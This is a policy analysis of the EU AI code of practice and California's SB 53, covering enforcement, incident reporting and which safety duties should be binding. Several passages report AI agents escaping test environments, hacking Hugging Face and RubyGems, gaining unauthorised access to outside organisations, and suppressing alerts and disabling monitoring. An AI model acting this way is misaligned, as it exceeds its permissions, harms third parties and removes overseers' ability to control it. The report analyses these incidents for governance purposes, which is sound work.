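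Under Measure 6.1, a company defines a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects given its models' current and probable future capabilities. Measure 6.2 requires protections that meet the goal, including those listed in an appendix. A company may replace listed protections with others that achieve the same objectives, for instance because its infrastructure is unusual.

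| Part of the commitment | What a signatory has to do |
|---|---|
| Adequate security for models and infrastructure | Required |
| A security goal that covers outside attackers and insiders | Required, but the company writes the goal |
| The specific protections in the appendix | Required unless the company replaces them with others that achieve the same objective |
| Timing | The company may phase protections in as a model becomes more capable |
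| Models less capable than one that anybody can already download | Exempt |

The rule in the third row is stricter than comply-or-explain because a company needs a substitute as well as a reason. It works best when the objective is specific. If the objective is to prevent any single employee from copying a model's weights, for example, a company could require two people to approve each access or use hardware that blocks copying, and an expert could judge whether either method works. That would be much harder to judge if the objective were only "adequate security".

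The security goal in Measure 6.1 leaves companies more discretion, because it requires them to plan for insiders but doesn't say how sophisticated an insider they have to stop. Two months before the code introduced this requirement, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards covers. The AI Office would have to decide whether this exclusion is compatible with the measure.

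Commitment 5, on safety mitigations such as filters, is looser still. Signatories must use mitigations that are "appropriate" and robust enough against people trying to get round them. The chapter gives examples, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests and giving access to vetted users first, but a signatory could skip any of them if its other mitigations were good enough. The chapter merely encourages some other practices. Its introductory recitals, for example, point out the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but no commitment requires companies to share either.

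Like ETSI's standard for AI security, the code is more specific about conventional security than about making models behave safely, where methods are less settled.

### Who signed and who refused

By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter.

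Which companies signed matters more than these totals. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under Article 55, so many of the signatories probably have no model that the chapter covers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed the full code. Meta is the most prominent company to refuse. None of the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, has signed.

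Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI agreed to sign only the safety and security chapter, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the rules were harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions were overreach. xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

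Outsiders can't easily tell whether Meta's alternative is any good. Meta has a public safety framework, but it doesn't appear to have published a comparison between its measures and the code's. Non-signatories have to give their explanation to the AI Office, but not to anyone else. This protects trade secrets and security details, but it also prevents researchers from studying these explanations as they have studied those of British and German companies, or checking whether the AI Office accepts weak ones.

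A company that signs the code declares its own compliance, and there is some reason to doubt that signing quickly changed what companies wrote. The code calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, but five months after it was published, Stelling and colleagues still gave low scores to the frameworks of signatories such as Anthropic and Cohere. These scores don't prove a breach, because the researchers used a stricter standard than the code, Cohere may not have had a model that the safety chapter covers, and companies can give the AI Office more than they publish. Still, outsiders can learn little about the quality of a company's framework from its signature.

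### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most capable models got additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission wanted to know:

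- how companies prevent people, or AI, from stealing their models;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Commission did not send these questions to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

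The Commission can increase the pressure in steps. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not answering. The AI Office can also evaluate a model or ask the company to take particular measures. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

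Two security incidents soon gave the Commission a reason to use these powers. In the summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

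Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So far the companies have faced questions and warnings, and there is no public sign of a fine or a restricted model. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

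Both companies are full signatories. Signing evidently doesn't protect a company from scrutiny after a serious incident, although it may have spared them some routine questions beforehand.

### Incidents that companies may not have to report

Article 55 makes reporting serious incidents mandatory, but a company first has to decide that an incident is serious. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. It did not file a formal report about an earlier incident, in May, in which its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv and said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty applies,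 so it is unclear whether OpenAI broke it.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers outcomes such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and major disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that breaks into a company's systems and does little damage might not qualify, even if it shows that the developer can't contain its models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies in practice now decide how, when and what to report.

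This is a weakness in the mandatory part of the system, and the code can't fully repair it. A more detailed description of reportable incidents would help signatories acting in good faith, but it wouldn't bind a company that hadn't signed, and a signatory could still argue that the Act itself required less.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Both of the summer's incidents happened during tests. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act does not cover the incidents.

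The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources also said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This might help the Commission's case, but the phrase was probably meant for planned trials, not for agents that escape.

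Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. The Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. This suits toys and medical devices, which can rarely hurt anyone while they are still in the laboratory, but an AI agent with internet access can hurt people before it leaves the laboratory.

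Signatories have promised more than the narrow reading of the Act would require, because the safety chapter covers a model's entire life, including development before release. If the lawyers who favour that reading are right, the commitments on pre-release development have no legal duty behind them and are pledges like those made at Seoul. The investigations could settle how much of the code is backed by binding law.

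Even where the Commission's powers clearly apply, they may not fit the problem. Taking a model off the EU market does not affect a more capable one that the company uses only internally. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also pointed out that a company can say it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He would like regulators to say which measures they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes its safety problems.

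### Staff and expertise

The AI Office may have too few staff, like many of the airport regulators that ICAO audited. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pisonero Hernández gives a similar figure of 40 people working on AI safety in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. When the code came out, the experts who led work on its safety chapter called for 100 staff in the safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the Act.

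If only 5 to 15 companies have duties under Article 55, 36 people is about two to seven per company. That is enough to read frameworks and ask informed questions, but probably too few to test every major release in depth, especially when the leading companies release several models a year. The number of companies may also grow. The experts warned that, unless the Commission raises the Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations, hundreds of models could pass it within a few years.

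The Commission has appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to support enforcement, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and ask for measures (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The AI Office has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could matter more than extra inspectors, since employees often know about a skipped procedure long before a regulator could find it.

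### Who defines "safe"

Even a regulator with enough staff would have to work with terms that companies define. Martino Lena argues that the code names the stages at which companies must disclose something but largely lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it.

One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's testing of its GPT-6 Astra model. When a model refuses a dangerous task, testers can't be sure whether it was unable to do it or only unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which is cautious because it may overstate the danger but is unlikely to understate it. Another company could count them as failures. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. It scores 70% if refusals count as successes and 30% if they count as failures. If the company requires stronger safeguards at 50%, the model needs them only under the first method.

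The safety chapter limits companies' discretion. For each main risk, a company has to define measurable levels based on what models can do, including at least one level that its model hasn't reached. It also has to leave a safety margin and justify its method. But the company still proposes how much risk is acceptable, and much of the text depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

This matters most for the decision to stop. Under Measure 4.2, signatories will develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The measure makes no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in that situation in February 2026, but it was still listed as a signatory in September. On paper, the code therefore holds Anthropic to a broader promise than its own policy does. How much broader depends on which risks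 Anthropic considers acceptable and whether the AI Office would ever overrule that judgment.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which companies have to make such judgements, and that companies state and explain their decision at each one. They could still decide as they liked. This would work like Hong Kong's mandatory disclosure requirements. It would make companies easier to compare, and a regulator could see which of them regularly made the less cautious choice, but it wouldn't establish which choices were acceptable. California also avoids that question, by holding companies to whatever they wrote themselves.

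Fixed definitions would have drawbacks too. Methods for testing AI change quickly, and a rule written in 2025 about how to count refusals could have made later evaluations worse. A reasonable compromise might be to fix the definitions that determine whether a safeguard applies and leave the other testing methods open.

### The precedent of the disinformation code

The EU has attached a voluntary code to a binding law before. In June 2022, 34 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter, signed a strengthened code of practice on disinformation. It contained 44 commitments and 128 specific measures in areas such as fact-checking, political advertising and researchers' access to data. Signatories chose the measures they considered relevant to their services.

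Twitter left the code in May 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company. The others stayed, but some of them reduced their commitments when the code was about to gain legal weight. In February 2025 the Commission endorsed it as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. From 1 July, the yearly independent audits of the largest platforms would also cover their commitments under the code. Before the change, the platforms submitted new lists of the measures they would follow. Democracy Reporting International, a research organisation, calculated that the large platforms had dropped about 31% of the measures they had signed up to in 2022. Google, for example, withdrew from the commitments on fact-checking.

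Companies may also have cut their commitments for reasons other than the prospect of audits. Google had already decided to stop carrying political advertising in the EU, so it no longer needed commitments on the subject. American politics had also turned against fact-checking, and in January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its programme in the United States. Still, the timing suggests that some companies were willing to make commitments only as long as nobody would check them. If so, the earlier, longer lists overstated what the code was achieving, and the shorter ones were more accurate.

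The AI code is less open to this kind of selective withdrawal. A company can opt out of a whole chapter, as xAI did with two of them, but it can't sign the safety chapter and reject only the measure on outside evaluators. A binding law also backed the code from the beginning, so companies knew what they were signing.

The risk of companies leaving will return when the Commission revises the code. It plans a review at least every two years, so the first is due by July 2027. Signatories will then be invited to sign the updated code, and those that object to stricter measures could refuse. They would still have to meet Article 55, just as Twitter, now X, still had to obey the Digital Services Act after it left the disinformation code. The Commission fined X €120 million under that law in December 2025, though for problems such as misleading verification badges, not disinformation. Whether AI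 companies stay will probably depend on how demanding the AI Office is with those that haven't signed. If it accepts a thin explanation from Meta and asks few questions, other companies will have little reason to accept a stricter code.

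## California's SB 53: a legal duty to follow a framework the company writes

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most capable AI models. Newsom then convened experts to propose a different approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). This led to SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

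The committee says SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law sets no safety standard of its own, but once a large developer publishes its explanation, it has a legal duty to follow it.

### What is mandatory

The strictest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliated companies. The table is based on the text of the law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI legislation.

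| Duty | Large frontier developers | Smaller frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one, follow it and review it every year | None |
| Report when releasing a model | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions |
| Risks from using models internally | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | None |
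| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Honesty | No materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following the framework | No materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel for concerns | No retaliation |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

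The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. SB 53 therefore clearly covers some risks from models that a company never releases, whereas lawyers still dispute how far the EU's AI Act covers them.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only category that doesn't require actual harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must still show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it. Kodama and Chen note that the EU code, by contrast,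 gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

### What the company decides

A framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" each subject. The company sets its own thresholds, chooses its safeguards and decides how far to follow national and international standards.

If a large developer promises in its framework that an independent team will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, it breaks the law by releasing a model that no outsider has tested. Another large developer, which wrote that it consults outside experts when it considers this useful, can do the same without breaking the law.

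A legal duty to follow a framework can also make a recommended provision mandatory. The European standard for AI security only recommends logging changes to a model's system prompt. But if a large developer promises to keep such a log in its SB 53 framework, California can fine it for not keeping one.

The company can later remove the promise from its framework. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either. This is similar to comply-or-explain, because a company may abandon a practice if it rewrites the framework and gives a reason. It breaks the law if it abandons the practice without changing the framework. Read literally, the 30-day deadline might even let a company weaken a safeguard, release a model and publish the change afterwards. A court could reject that reading, since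 the company also has to follow the framework it has published.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The state could compare the two versions in an investigation.

### Penalties and enforcement

Only California's attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties. A company faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to follow its framework, missing a required report or making a misleading statement. It has a defence for a misleading statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The law has no such defence for failing to follow the framework, so a company that misreads its own framework in good faith could still violate the law.

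For any company large enough to face these penalties, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The total could be higher if a court finds many violations, but the law has no rule for counting them, so releasing a model without a promised test might be one violation or several. The penalty section doesn't cover smaller frontier developers.

SB 53 also gives no agency the power to inspect developers or test their models. The Office of Emergency Services, which handles disasters for the state, receives the incident reports and the summaries on internal use. Both are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will see only an annual report of anonymous, combined information, first due in 2027.

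The attorney general may therefore depend heavily on employees to find out about a broken promise. SB 53 gives special protection to staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them sues over retaliation and shows that reporting a concern contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. Kodama and Chen add that general Californian law protects all the company's employees in the state, including those outside the safety team, when they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of SB 53.

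### Whether liability makes frameworks vaguer

A company that can be fined for violating its own framework has an incentive to write vaguer commitments. The fines are small for companies of this size, so the incentive may come more from the prospect of an investigation or an embarrassing court case. Nobody seems to have systematically compared frameworks from before and after the law took effect, and the few relevant documents offer mixed evidence.

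Anthropic provides the clearest sign of the incentive. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document describing what it thinks best practice should be, even where this "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. The split allows Anthropic to make ambitious promises outside the document that contains its enforceable ones. A more innocent explanation is that a document written to meet legal requirements is a poor place to work out new ideas.

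The split may protect Anthropic less than it appears to. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits. The ban on misleading statements also applies to anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, in any document.

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development from its voluntary policy. Despite the timing, this is weak evidence that liability makes companies weaken their commitments, because Anthropic had already declared that policy separate from its legal compliance and gave competition as its reason for the change. Anthropic had praised SB 53 for preventing developers from quietly abandoning their transparency practices, but the law still lets them drop a promise about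 when to stop development if they do so openly.

The SaferAI researchers found in December 2025 that vague wording was also common before the law applied. Some companies may have been preparing for SB 53 by then, but many had first published their frameworks before it passed.

Other requirements push companies towards more detail. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written for an imaginary developer. METR based the August 2025 version mainly on the EU code. The November version also draws on SB 53 and adds a section on reporting risks from internal use and a log of changes to the framework, both of which match duties in that law. The summary also became firmer on outside assessment, which in the August version "may inform decisions". In the November version, the developer gives independent evaluators access to its most capable models, except those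 about as safe as earlier ones.

METR's example shows how the two sets of rules could reinforce each other, but not how companies respond to liability, because METR can't be fined for breaking a template. Signatories to the EU code are expected to provide details such as measurable risk levels. If a large developer publishes one framework for both the EU and California, its voluntary European commitments become enforceable in California.

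SB 53 has probably made companies write about more subjects, and it may have encouraged Anthropic to keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. There is no good evidence yet that frameworks in general have become vaguer.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A possible test of the adherence duty came within weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law.

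The disputed clause requires models with high cyber risk to have special safeguards that prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that they weren't required. In its safety report on the model, it said they were needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the report clarified what the company had meant. It was also "confident" that it complied with SB 53.

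Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company must also be right that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It based that conclusion on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. To win in court, the attorney general might therefore have to prove both the clause's meaning and the model's capabilities.

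Nathan Calvin of Encode said the clause didn't look ambiguous, and the Midas Project argued that if it was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. SB 53 would have allowed the company to narrow the clause in January, publish its justification and release the model under the new wording. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against whoever wrote it, but it is unclear whether they would treat a safety framework the same way. If they don't, companies have a reason to leave their promises ambiguous.

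The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the allegation remains unproven. It does show that outsiders can use published frameworks to compare a company's promises with its releases. The Midas Project could have made the same complaint under a purely voluntary framework, but OpenAI would have had less reason to defend its reading in legal terms.

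### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. His office had already opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

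The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law rather than SB 53's penalty provisions. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites both laws, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the same two grounds. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it, but the penalties would still come from the Unfair Competition Law.

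| | SB 53 | The suit |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants |
| Court order to change practices | Only in retaliation cases | Requested |
| Repayment of money and surrender of profits | No | Requested |

The remedies may explain the choice. If a court counted each of the more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would be only about $400,000. The court might well count violations differently, but an order on how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 doesn't offer, would probably matter more than the fine.

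The facts also fit the older laws more easily. The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming it kept such tests under strict control. Under the older laws, the state only has to show unfair or deceptive conduct, or unreasonable interference with the public's rights. It doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt or that more than $1 billion of property was at stake.

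One allegation in the complaint, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", does resemble a breach of a duty to follow a framework. But those policies may not be part of the framework that OpenAI publishes, and SB 53 makes only the published framework binding. A developer could therefore avoid penalties under SB 53 by keeping its stricter rules internal, although the state may still use those rules against it under another law, as this suit shows.

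OpenAI disputes the case. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI developer has identified. The company says it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack and published detailed reports, including independent ones. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

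The suit also suggests that SB 53's reporting duty is too narrow. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents, and the complaint accuses the company of refusing to give investigators detailed information about the rest. Most of them probably weren't reportable under SB 53, because nobody seems to have been injured. Some might have qualified as deception of the developer. Boone notes that in October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. That would count if the agents deceived the company and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, but the company is the first to judge whether they did.

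### Trust and verification

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the audits wouldn't start until 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't require audits. Companies must describe their approach to outside assessment and, at each release, say how far outside evaluators were involved, though they could apparently say that none were.

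*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without robust outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The Hugging Face attack partly fits this worry, because the state sued after a highly visible attack, but a company that quietly skips a promised evaluation may leave no evidence that an outsider can find.

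*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, makes a more favourable case for the law. It argues that AI changes so quickly that rules written too early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify their claims.

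This is a good argument for starting with flexible frameworks, but SB 53 can produce useful evidence only if companies disclose enough for others to learn from and someone checks what they disclose. So far, the law relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their disclosures.

Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and identify three areas where California needs to do more:

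- strengthen the network of organisations that can evaluate models and assess developers;
- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents;
- prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow very quickly.

They also treat some basic choices as unsettled, including how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. A state that asked for more detail could make the duty to follow a framework easier to enforce, but companies would probably have to revise their frameworks more often.

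Since the report was written, one of its writers has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the outcome. These moves are a reason not to treat the report as a detached assessment of the law, though they don't make its argument wrong.

California has started on the first item. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the state's legislature passed a measure around the beginning of September 2026 creating a framework for "Independent Verification Organizations" that can test frontier models before release. Albergotti doubts that such laws can keep up with the technology. Recognised testers could ease the shortage that led the drafters of SB 53 to delay audits until 2030, but a developer that doesn't have to use them can still release a model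 without an outside test.

### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen compared the two laws in January 2026 and found RAISE quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days.

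A twelve-day difference can matter a great deal if the cause of an incident is still active. A developer that discovers a reportable deception by one of its models on 1 March could wait until 16 March to tell California, unless lives were in imminent danger, but would have to tell New York by about 4 March. Earlier reports will contain more mistakes, but SB 53 lets developers amend a report when they learn more, so accuracy is a weak argument for the longer deadline.

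The difference in detail may have a larger effect. If a large developer publishes one framework for both states, it will have to include the detail New York requires. California's attorney general could then enforce that detail as part of the framework, without any change to SB 53. A company could avoid this by writing a separate framework for each state, but it would then have to explain why one describes its safeguards more fully than the other.

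States still differ on whom and what to regulate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules up to June 2026, warns that seemingly small disagreements over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation. These disagreements also affect compliance, because an incident could be reportable in one state but not in another. A shorter reporting deadline doesn't help if the incident falls outside the state's definition.

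SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal law could replace much of it. Even without such a law, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers meet a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. SB 53 has no similar option for frameworks, so a developer would still have to write and follow its own.

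## Which obligations should be binding

The earlier cases differ in who gets hurt when an organisation skips a practice and in who can do something about it.

| Case | Who bears the harm | Can outsiders see an omission? | Who judges explanations | What the judge can do | What happened to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK governance code | Mainly shareholders | Usually, but not for internal controls | Investors | Sell shares or vote against the board | 39 of 100 companies disclosed a departure in 2026 |
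| German governance code | Mainly shareholders | Yes for "shall" provisions, rarely for suggestions | Investors, often a controlling owner | Sell shares or vote against the board | Companies rejected 1.7% of items in the top index and 29% in the General Standard |
| Hong Kong governance code | Mainly shareholders | Yes for comply-or-explain provisions, rarely for recommended ones | Investors | Sell shares or vote against the board | 51% disclosed an internal audit function before the change, and 97% declared compliance after it |
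| Runway safety areas | Passengers and crew | Yes, by measuring | National regulators | Order changes, if national law allows it | 57% of states had not regulated or ensured the required area |
| UK device security law | Buyers, and strangers whom hacked devices attack | Yes for reporting policies | Nobody, since the law accepts no explanations | A regulator can fine the company | Reporting policies rose from 9.7% of manufacturers worldwide in 2018 to 40.5% in 2025 |
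| AI companies' pledges | Largely the public | Partly | Nobody | Nothing formal | Public evidence for 53% of the 2023 indicators |
| AI companies' own frameworks | Largely the public | Rarely | Reviewers who need the company's permission | Publish criticism | Median score of 18% for what the frameworks promise |
| EU code of practice | Largely the public | The AI Office can, but the public mostly can't | The AI Office | Demand documents, fine the company or restrict a model | 21 full signatories and one partial one, with unknown effects on practice |
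| California's SB 53 | Largely the public | Yes for a missing framework, rarely for a broken promise | Nobody has to approve them | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | No figures yet |

Governance codes rely on investors to protect their own money. British investors often ignored companies' explanations, but they at least had a reason to read them. Severe AI harms would fall largely on people who own no shares in the developer, while its shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

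Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is worth $100 billion and that a catastrophe would destroy the company and do $1 trillion of damage to everyone else. A $2 billion safeguard would lower the probability of the catastrophe by one percentage point. Shareholders would rather skip it, because it would save them an expected $1 billion, which is less than it costs, even though it would save everyone else an expected $10 billion. A better explanation wouldn't change the shareholders' minds, because they already understand the risk correctly. For safeguards like this one, comply-or-explain needs a judge who represents the public.

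### Five tests for a binding rule

The case for a mandatory provision is stronger if skipping the practice could badly harm people outside the company. This test rests mainly on economic reasoning like the example above, but device security offers some evidence. Four years after Britain published its voluntary code, only 27% of consumer device manufacturers gave people a way to report security flaws. In a later survey that isn't directly comparable, 44 of 48 makers of business devices had a reporting policy, perhaps because insecure devices harm the businesses that buy them.

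The case for making a practice binding is also stronger when competition pushes companies to skip it. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI's framework lets the company lower some safeguards if a rival has already released a similar model without them. The companies' own statements are strong evidence that competition weakens voluntary commitments, but weaker evidence that a law would help, because the law may not apply to their rivals.

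Before an obligation becomes binding, specialists should also agree well enough on what good practice is. The UK code dropped its ban on chairmen sitting on pay committees after many companies refused to follow it. If the ban had been law, it would have been harder to correct. This is only one example, about a fairly minor matter, so its support for the test is modest.

An obligation should be binding only if someone can check compliance. The cases support this test best. After British law required device manufacturers to publish timelines for handling flaw reports, the share of reporting policies with timelines rose from under half to 68% within two years. By contrast, all 400 companies in a Hong Kong sample declared that they followed a provision on corporate culture, a claim outsiders can hardly disprove. Someone also has to do the checking. At Muan airport, compliance with a binding rule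 against rigid structures was easy to check, but officials left a concrete structure in place.

Finally, a binding rule should do little harm if it turns out to be wrong, or be easy to reverse. The evidence on this point is the weakest, because none of the cases measured the harm from a mistaken binding rule. Researchers thought Britain would lose little by making two board provisions compulsory, but that was because at least 95% of companies already followed them.

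A practice doesn't have to pass all five tests. If skipping it could do great harm to outsiders and competition pushes companies to skip it, they shouldn't be free to decide for themselves. The provision should then be mandatory if specialists agree on the practice, a regulator can check it, and wrongly requiring it would do little harm. Otherwise it should be comply-or-explain, and a company whose explanation the regulator rejects should have to follow the provision or face a penalty. Practices can stay recommended if skipping them could do little harm or if they are still experimental.

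Whether a provision is binding and how detailed it is are separate choices. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) examines the maximum level of detail that requirements should have for each of nine AI safety practices, and who should specify them. A law can require a general goal, such as protecting a model from theft, and leave the methods to a regulator, a standards body or the company.

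### What governments and companies have proposed

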